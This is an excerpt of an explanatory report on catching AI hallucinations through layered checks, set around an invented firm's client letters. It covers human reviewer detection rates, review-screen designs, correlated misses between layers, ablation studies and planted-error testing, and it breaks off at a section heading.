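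A random sample of unflagged letters provides the missing evidence. The firm could pick 300 a month and have its labellers check them against the contracts, before release if possible so that it can correct any errors. At the current rate they would find about four false letters. That gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 3.4%, or between about 50 and 320 missed errors a month. If the rate stayed the same, four months of samples would narrow the interval to between 0.8% and 2.2%. The firm should start a new count whenever the model or the check changes.

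## What human reviewers catch, what they miss and what helps

The invented firm relies on its reviewers to catch half of the false letters they read. Researchers measure such a rate by planting errors in AI output, giving it to people who might check it in their work and counting how many errors they correct. The results vary widely with the task, the reader's experience and the screen layout. People who miss an error are often confident that there wasn't one.

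### Programmers and faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, it passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read, run and edit the code or question the agent about it.

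Programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They had rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The kind of defect mattered more than Python skill, with success rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a detection rate means little without a description of the errors.

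Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that slower readers find more defects.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Wrong advice from AI lowers doctors' diagnostic scores even if they have trained to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on language models diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic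 reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. They named the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the other group.

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases averaged about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than from following bad advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy below its baseline.

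Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how an AI assistant both helped and harmed doctors' accuracy. They asked 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When a doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions (65%).

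The largest effect comes from an experiment that did not use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
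|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers supplied the suggestions and presented them as AI advice, so the experiment measures how people respond to such advice, not how well any real product works. Even so, the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not measure whether doctors noticed the chatbot's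 errors.

### Doctors who edit drafted messages

Editing a drafted reply is the task closest to the firm's. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, asked six cancer specialists in Boston to answer messages from invented patients, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

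The edited replies were similar in content to the drafts and clearly different from what doctors wrote unaided. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the unaided replies, but less often told the patient to come in or explained what the doctor would do next. Two doctors who answered the same message unaided hardly agreed on what to say (kappa = 0.10), but they agreed much more after editing a draft (0.52). The higher agreement could mean that care was more consistent, or that both doctors had replaced their own judgement with the model's.

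In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctors judged that a draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one rating a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the case was. The researchers planted no errors and did not report how many of the dangerous passages survived editing, so the study shows how strongly a draft influences the final reply but gives no detection rate.

Doctors and nurses don't use most AI-drafted replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three hospital systems, staff initially used between 12% and 20% of drafts. In one of these systems, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of use, 19.4%, among 75 health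 workers in New York. These figures suggest that staff don't simply approve every draft, but they don't measure how many errors remain in the drafts staff do use.

### Lawyers and courts

Evidence about lawyers comes mainly from mistakes that someone later discovered. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew each year. Nobody knows how many other fabrications lawyers removed before filing, so the count can't give a detection rate. Judges can also miss fabrications. In a case described in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a lawyer filed invented precedents without noticing, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside.

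Human review was already unreliable before AI. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment, usually a win for the creditor because the debtor did not respond. In 37 cases, the papers contained errors that needed correcting before judgment. Four had major defects that should have prevented the judgment. An organisation that wants to know whether AI has made its work less accurate therefore also has to measure its error rate from before AI.

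### Invented references in scientific papers

The largest study of errors that people missed in real work is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (manuscripts posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles. References suit a large audit because software can look up whether a cited paper exists.

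Software first searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search resolved some of these.

A real reference may go unmatched because it is misprinted or the work is too obscure for the databases. The researchers therefore used the years before chatbots as a baseline. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they attributed only the rise to hallucination. For example, if the share rose from 1% to 1.4%, they would estimate that 0.4% of references were hallucinated. This method estimates how many references are hallucinated but does not identify which ones.

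| Collection | Estimated hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections took in 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. Papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more hallucinated references, which suggests that AI caused the rise but does not rule out other causes. The estimate covers only invented titles, not real papers cited for claims they do not make, which the researchers believe are more common. Most of the affected papers contain just a few invented references among many real ones.

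Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations passed moderation. The researchers then checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. The journal versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references.

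The 21.2% and 85.3% figures measure how many invented references get through several rounds of expert reading when checking references is not clearly anyone's job. Nobody asked moderators to audit reference lists, so the 21.2% is not their detection rate. They reject manuscripts for other faults, which often accompany invented references, so they stop some of these references by accident. A moderator who looked up every title would probably catch far more. The 85.3% covers only preprints that reached a journal and leaves out any that editors turned down. The audit did not record whether peer reviewers had looked up any references.

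Looking up a title is also becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references in Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear there because other papers cite them. A reviewer who sees such an entry may take it as proof that the paper exists. Opening the paper itself avoids this mistake.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers cannot reliably identify a language model's false sentences by how they read, because they are as fluent as the true ones. Many researchers suspect that fluency makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly, and the radiologists followed wrong suggestions that gave only a category, with no accompanying prose.

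Limited attention is a better-established cause of automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They explained the bias by how people divide their attention between tasks. People are most likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about, so a reviewer with a long queue of drafts will tend to check less.

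Rare errors are harder to keep looking for. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people watching for an occasional signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. AI errors can be very rare. An average article in the PubMed Central sample has about 51 references, so at a rate of 0.27%, a peer reviewer would have to look up every reference in about seven articles to find one invented title. In one set of clinical summaries that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, only 1.47% of cases contained a hallucination.

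A visible mistake can make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for task difficulty, but the 1 in 11 figure comes from just six people. Over the whole experiment, participants did about as well on silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

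The automatic check helps the invented firm's reviewers because about one flagged letter in four is false, compared with one in 78 unflagged letters. A reviewer who reads 35 flagged letters a day will encounter nine or ten false ones. At that rate, a reviewer reading unflagged letters would go more than two days, on average, between false ones.

People with less expertise find plausible errors harder to recognise. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. The citation audit found a similar pattern on arXiv, where senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. They may have known the literature less well, but they may also have relied more on AI.

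Reviewers can find some errors only by opening the source. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal research tools that produce reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases for principles the cases do not contain. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so they are least likely to check the claims that take the most work to verify.

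Reviewers can still miss omissions when they open the source. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in a legal draft indicates which precedent or fact is missing, so a reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the work. A reviewer at the firm could check every sentence of a letter against the contract and still not notice that the exit fee is missing from the letter.

### Where review works, and how long it takes

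Review can remove most errors when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who check notes of their own consultations can compare them with what they remember, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. A reviewer at the firm has neither advantage, because the reviewer may never have spoken to the client and a wrong notice period still makes sense in its sentence.

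People and models can also do better together. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which 13 eye specialists answered questions like those patients ask. Specialists who edited GPT-4's drafts produced the best answers overall, ahead of specialists and chatbots working alone, and reported that editing took less time than writing from scratch.

In busy clinics, the time saved tends to disappear. In one of the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, drafts did not change the time staff spent reading and writing messages, although staff found the work less tiring. In another, doctors spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave them unnecessary text to read. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth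 study of 146,000 messages, in which drafts were often too long and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that a doctor would have to remove.

For longer documents, *For the record* cites simulated tests in which editing a clinical note took an average of 4.5 minutes. If staff time costs £30 an hour, the invented firm's £6 per review pays for 12 minutes, so a reviewer can check 35 letters in a seven-hour day. Twelve minutes should be enough to find the notice period in a contract, but not to read a long contract from beginning to end.

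### Showing the source beside each claim

Some of the remedies researchers have tested make the source easier to check. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts in the question that its answer relied on. People checked these answers in about 47 seconds each, nearly 25% less time than answers without highlights. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), showing web search results alongside a model's answers helped people detect hallucinations, and also lowered their opinion of the system because they could see its mistakes.

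A source can also lead a reader to accept a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge whether each citation supported CORA's answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one did. Apparent support was useful when CORA was right. Doctors who had started out wrong switched to the correct answer 77% of the time with it and 34% without it.

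The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, so a doctor who was already wavering may have read the source more generously. But the earlier example of a contract whose clause 31 doubles the 30 days' notice in clause 12 illustrates the danger. If the screen shows only clause 12 beside the claim "30 days", the reviewer will probably approve the letter faster and more confidently than if it showed no clause at all. The software should therefore display any clause that changes the one it quotes, and let the reviewer open the whole contract in one click.

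Explanations from the AI have helped reviewers less reliably than sources have. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and others in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

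### Marking doubtful claims

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of displaying the same AI answers about the internal documents of fictional companies. Twelve people used the answers to take short multiple-choice quizzes, with up to five minutes per answer and access to the documents throughout. About two-thirds of the answers contained one or two planted errors. Three of the displays highlighted sentences that GPT-5 had marked as doubtful after checking every sentence against the documents.

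| What the screen showed | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting clearly helped, but the differences between them could be due to chance. People took about 11% longer with separate colours than with a single colour. Participants ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, although it did not improve their scores further. They also opened the documents less often with it, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 when they saw only the colours. The evidence for that difference is weak, but some participants wrote that the explanations saved them effort or let them answer at once. A firm choosing between review screens should therefore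 count the errors reviewers catch with each, not just ask which they prefer.

The marks in this experiment were unusually accurate. The checker highlighted all 104 false sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so 85% of its marks were right. At the invented firm, only 27% of flags are right and the check misses 40% of the false letters. Kamei and colleagues also tested inaccurate marks by reversing the labels on half of a further 20 answers. People got 78.6% of the questions right with reversed labels and 90.0% with correct ones. Everyone took this test last and the questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, people did about as well with reversed labels as they had without any highlighting.

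In a larger trial of warnings, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomly divided 72 doctors, all with AI training, into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation based on the average rating from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

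Both groups faced the same planted errors, so comparing them tests a remedy directly. The comparison does not separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The gain also depends on the three models detecting ChatGPT's errors, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could well do harm.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's should reduce its influence on them, but the evidence for this is limited. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and others that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, which does not point to a clear advantage for either order.

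People who commit to an answer before seeing another can still give up a right one. All the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded their own answer before they saw CORA's, but they still abandoned it in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the doctors might have done even worse in that order.

A firm's software could hide the notice period stated in a draft letter, ask the reviewer to enter it from the contract, and then compare the two numbers. The reviewer would have to open the contract instead of simply agreeing with the draft. Doing this for a whole letter would cancel most of the time saved by having a draft, but checking a single important fact this way would take less time.

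### Training, warnings and feedback

People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Warnings seem to work for some errors and not for others. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students who were warned about summaries checked them significantly more often, though this does not necessarily mean they found more errors. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect.

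Feedback on a reviewer's own misses looks more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their solutions had performed. The programmers then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The programmers' confidence predicted their results no better than before, and it remained high even when they had missed a defect.

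### Checklists, protected time and a second reviewer

None of these experiments tested a checklist. Cossio lists prompts for a justification, a related idea, as a possible design remedy. In the closest result, AI reviewers found 22% of Alharbi's planted errors, up from 12%, when their instructions specified which comparisons to make. People may respond differently, and may start ticking boxes without looking. A useful checklist item would require something the reviewer can get only from the source, such as the number of the clause that sets the notice period. A final item could have the reviewer list the contract terms the letter leaves out.

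Protected time, meaning hours set aside only for review, is another recommendation that has not been tested directly. It fits the research on divided attention, and the programmers who found defects took longer. But no experiment has randomly given some reviewers more time than others and counted the errors each group caught.

The evidence for adding a second independent reviewer is only indirect. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated references were much more common in papers by one author or a small team than in papers by large teams. Large teams may have more readers who could notice an invented title, but they may also use AI less or include more experienced authors. The precedents that got past both a lawyer and a judge show that two checks can fail on the same error. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved the letter may trust that approval, so the firm should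 hide it from the second reviewer.

In the invented firm, the check flags 665 letters, of which 180 are false, and reviewers catch 90 of those. Having a second person read all 665 or doubling the time for each review would cost another £3,990. At £200 per false letter, either change pays for itself if it catches at least 20 of the 90 that reviewers now miss. A second reviewer would catch 45 of them if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, but the figure could easily fall below 20 if both tend to overlook the same errors. The firm can test for this by planting known errors in a few letters and having both people read them.

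## How the layers work together and how to test them

A second layer, such as another reviewer, adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Designers of layered systems often assume that each layer catches its usual share of whatever the previous one missed. Under that assumption, if an automatic check misses 40% of false letters and reviewers miss 50%, together they miss only 20%.

### The HALO design

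Răduță and colleagues state this assumption openly in their account of HALO (Hallucination-Aware Layered Oversight), a design that comes from the software vendor FlowX.AI and dates from July 2026. They write that the escape rate is "the product of the layers' individual misses". HALO has six layers:

1. The model answers from approved documents that the software retrieves.
2. The software fixes the order of the steps and limits how often the model can call tools.
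3. An AI judge scores the answer, and exact checks look for each value in the source.
4. If the score is too low, the software declines to answer or passes the request to a person.
5. A log records every retrieval, tool call and model call.
6. Continuous monitoring raises an alert when quality slips, and software then proposes and tests fixes.

For any one answer, the miss rates of at most three of these layers can be multiplied together. The fourth layer acts on the third layer's scores, so it lets through anything the third scored too highly. The log doesn't stop errors, and monitoring mostly affects later answers.

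In the paper's case study, an imaginary insurer's hallucination rate falls from 0.28 to 0.08 after a fix. Răduță and colleagues say these figures are illustrative, so they are not evidence of how well HALO works. Their only real test covers two signals from the third layer, on 2,700 answers in which people had marked the hallucinations. They measured how often each signal ranked a hallucinated answer as riskier than a sound one, where guessing would score 0.5. Matching values to the source scored 0.64 and an AI judge scored 0.846. The average of the two signals scored 0.841, slightly worse than the judge alone. Răduță and colleagues suggest letting either signal alone withhold an answer, but they did not test this. They leave a test of all six layers to future work.

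### Multiplying the misses at the invented firm

On paper, the invented firm does very well. The better model leaves 500 of the original 800 false drafts, or 62.5%. The generation-time rules leave 300 of those, or 60%. With the miss rates of the check and the reviewers, the product is

800 × 0.625 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 60 false letters a month,

well below the firm's limit of 100. But the firm's reviewers read only flagged letters. The 120 false letters that the check misses go straight to clients, and so do the 90 flagged ones that reviewers pass, which makes 210.

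The layers' miss rates can be multiplied together only if reviewers read every letter and the firm corrects every false letter the check flags, even when the reviewer sees nothing wrong with it. For example, a second person could rewrite each flagged passage using the contract.

| Arrangement | False letters that reach clients |
|---|---|
| Reviewers read only flagged letters | 120 + 90 = 210 |
| Reviewers read every letter and have the final say | 300 × 0.5 = 150 |
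| Reviewers read every letter, and the firm corrects all flagged errors | 300 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 60 |
| The same, but the two layers' misses correlate at 0.4 | 300 × 0.298 = about 89 |

In the second arrangement, the check helps only if its flags help reviewers find errors. The third arrangement costs £60,000 a month in reading time, as much as all 300 false letters would cost if they reached clients.

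The last row uses a formula for two layers with miss rates *m₁* and *m₂*, whose misses have a correlation of *r*:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + r × √( m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂) )

If the misses are independent, *r* is 0 and the joint miss rate is the product of the two miss rates. With *r* at 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.245, or 0.298. The highest correlation possible with these two miss rates is about 0.82. At that correlation, reviewers would miss every false letter that the check missed, and 120 would reach clients.

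Multiplication gives the right answer if the firm measures each layer on the errors that earlier layers let through. It measured the rules' 60% this way, on the 500 false drafts that the better model still produced. But it measured the reviewers' 50% on letters that the check had flagged, and reviewers may do much worse on the letters it passed.

### Why the same errors get past several layers

Two layers can miss the same letters, even if neither influences the other, because some errors are hard to spot. Suppose 150 of the 300 false letters contain a subtle error, which the check misses 70% of the time and reviewers miss 80% of the time. The other 150 contain an obvious error, which the check misses 10% of the time and reviewers miss 20% of the time. On average, the check still misses 40% and reviewers 50%. But of the 120 letters that pass the check, 105 contain subtle errors. Reviewers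 would miss 84 of those and 3 of the 15 with obvious errors. That leaves 87 false letters, instead of the 60 expected from the average miss rates.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when an answer must pass a series of similar checks. In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong before any checks, and each check on its own catches 70% of the wrong ones.

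| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those released, if misses are independent | If misses correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Someone who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the error rate 20-fold after five checks, because the errors that survive early checks are the most likely to get past later ones. If some errors get past every check of a given kind, adding more checks of that kind never removes them. Han therefore recommends a check that uses different evidence, such as an outside source or a calculation. These results come from a mathematical model, and its value depends on how strongly real checks correlate.

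For AI judges, the correlation is high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so better judges may also make more similar errors. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models repeated language models' errors, and that running one kind after the other brought little improvement.

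Models are particularly poor at checking their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on errors they could correct when someone else presented them. When the same errors appeared in their own output, the models failed to correct 64.5% of them on average. Inserting a word that signals a correction reduced this failure rate by 89%, so much of the problem was that the models didn't start looking for errors.

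Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

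Layers that work in different ways tend to fail more independently of each other. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested software that screens AI agents' actions. Fixed rules and an AI judge together missed 1.3% of dangerous actions, about the rate predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. Two AI judges together missed 5.2%, compared with a predicted 1.1%.

None of these studies measured the correlation between an automatic check and a human reviewer, so the firm's figure of 0.4 is a guess. According to the research agenda *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a key unanswered question is whether protection layers fail independently enough for a layered defence to give real assurance.

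### How one layer changes another

Improving one layer can make the next one less effective. When drafts improve, reviewers see fewer errors and may check less carefully. Suppose a new model halves the false drafts from 300 to 150, in the arrangement where reviewers read everything and the firm corrects all flagged errors. If reviewers still caught half of the errors that reached them, 30 would escape. If they became less careful and caught only a quarter, 45 would. That is still fewer than the original 60, but the firm would overestimate the new model's benefit if it assumed that reviewers stay equally alert.

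A rule can also make an error harder to detect, as when token masking replaces an invalid contract number with a real but wrong one.

People also tend to rely on the layer after their own. The team that runs the check may lower its release threshold because reviewers will read the doubtful letters, while the reviewers assume the software has already checked the figures. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, a framework from the accounting and consulting firm by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, proposes naming one person to run each control from day to day and another to answer for it if it fails. Naming them makes it harder to leave an error for someone else, although the framework does not test whether this reduces errors.

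Layers can also help each other. A model that cites a clause for each claim saves the reviewer from searching the contract. A later step can also reveal a mistake in an earlier one. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes software that turns written rules about who may see or change data into a form a computer can enforce. One model first classifies each sentence as a permission, a ban or another type of rule, and a later step extracts the details. If the details don't fit the type, the software classifies the sentence again. On one set of 75 sentences, this raised the share classified correctly from 69.3% to 94.7%.

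Reviewers' corrections can improve earlier layers in the same way. Suppose the invented firm's reviewers record the cause of each error, and 20 of the 90 letters they correct in a month relied on a superseded contract. The firm can add a rule to retrieve only the contract in force, which also prevents the error in letters that no reviewer would have read. The corrections can also serve as training examples, but they come mostly from flagged letters, so the firm needs to add errors from its random samples of unflagged letters.

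### Studies that remove layers one at a time

Researchers usually measure what each layer contributes by switching it off and repeating the test. Few studies do this for hallucination, and those that do cover only some of the layers. A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers since September 2025 on removing layers and on joint miss rates found no experiment that tested training, generation-time rules and human review together. Such experiments may exist in older papers or in papers published only in journals.

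In *Melo*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested three layers in a music assistant on the Chinese streaming service NetEase Cloud Music. The assistant sometimes misread requests, for instance taking "Africa" to mean the continent instead of the Toto song. The first layer looks up each name in the music catalogue. The second is a set of instructions for weighing the results, and the third is a set of coded rules that block known kinds of mistake.

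| Layers in use | Names misidentified |
|---|---|
| All three | 9.6% |
| Catalogue look-up and instructions | 10.8% |
| Catalogue look-up only | 13.4% |
| None | 17.4% |

The layers removed a little under half of the errors and added about four seconds to a typical answer. The contribution of the coded rules is uncertain, because the error rate with all three layers varied by about two points between runs. The requests came from a set of 298 chosen to include many difficult ones, so error rates in normal use are probably lower. Wang and colleagues also ran a live trial with about a million users, but it tested the whole product and measured how long people used it and whether they came back, not how many errors they saw.

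Removing a layer can make a system look more productive. *FactReview* (2026) describes software that checks the claims in scientific papers. When the researchers removed its check of experimental design, the software reached a verdict on more claims, but its rate of wrongly accepting claims as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.7%. Removing the comparison with earlier literature reduced the share of known problems the software found by 14.6 percentage points.

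This method can underestimate layers that catch the same errors. If two checks both find every wrong date, removing either one changes nothing, and a firm might conclude that it needs neither. Testing every combination avoids this mistake. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which a model writes encyclopaedia articles, tested three settings in all eight combinations on 500 articles. Combining a step called self-grounding with calibrated prompts raised precision by only 1.6 percentage points and cost about 33% more. The researchers left both out of their large runs.

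A layer can also stop helping when the model changes. *Text2NGAC* retrieves glossary entries for each sentence. Removing them lowered accuracy by 20 points on one set of documents and 62 on another with an older version of DeepSeek's model, but made no measurable difference with a newer version. Having several models review the first model's work, and then correcting the results, helped with both versions.

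Published frameworks that combine several layers offer weaker evidence. The *Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation in High-Stakes Applications* reports 89% accuracy on 100 questions, against 59% for GPT-4 alone. Many of the questions concerned a small set of internal documents that GPT-4 alone did not have. When asked about the minimum investment in a "Quantum Fund", for example, GPT-4 alone described George Soros's fund of that name. Much of the gain may therefore come from supplying the documents. The test did not remove layers one at a time, and software judged the answers without expert review.

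### Sending known errors through the whole chain

The invented firm can measure its own joint miss rate by planting errors. It takes 200 sound drafts, inserts one error in each and runs them through the automatic check. It then mixes them with several hundred sound letters and gives them all to reviewers, with the flags hidden. The software holds back the planted letters at the last step so that none reaches a client. Suppose these are the results:

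| | Reviewers caught it | Reviewers missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Check caught it | 80 | 40 |
| Check missed it | 20 | 60 |

The check missed 80 errors (40%) and reviewers missed 100 (50%). If their misses were independent, 40 errors would have got past both. Instead, 60 did (30%), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate is 24% to 37%. At those rates, between about 72 and 110 of the firm's 300 real false letters would escape if reviewers read everything and the firm corrected all flagged errors. That range includes the limit of 100, so the test alone can't show whether the arrangement would meet it.

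The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because errors chosen for convenience can give misleading results, as *Text2NGAC* shows. It first planted eight kinds of fault, each aimed at one of its checks. The software caught none of the permissions added without a supporting sentence, which was a serious gap. After a repair, it caught all of these and 99.7% of the 918 planted faults overall.

They then planted four further kinds of fault, modelled on mistakes the software had made. It caught at least 96% of three kinds but only 9% of the fourth, in which a rule about one item became a rule about the larger record containing it. For example, permission to change a patient's ID number would become permission to change the whole patient record. A new check that compared each rule with its source sentence found 114 of these 120 faults. A similar error in a client's letter might be "notice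 in writing" where the contract requires notice by registered post.

The firm can take many of its planted errors from mistakes its labellers have found. Alharbi gives patterns for others, such as strengthening a claim ("performs comparably" becomes "consistently surpasses") or reversing a statement in one place while leaving it correct elsewhere. For example, a letter with a planted error could say "you can leave early" when the contract allows it only with the supplier's consent.

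Errors planted in finished drafts test only the check and the reviewers. To test the earlier layers, the firm must plant errors in the input. It can put a superseded contract in the client's file, leave the contract out, or have the client's message state the wrong notice period. It then records which layer, if any, stops the error. Such tests probably make reviewers look somewhat better than they are, because planted errors make false letters more common, and people find errors more easily when they are common.

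### Estimating the errors that nobody found

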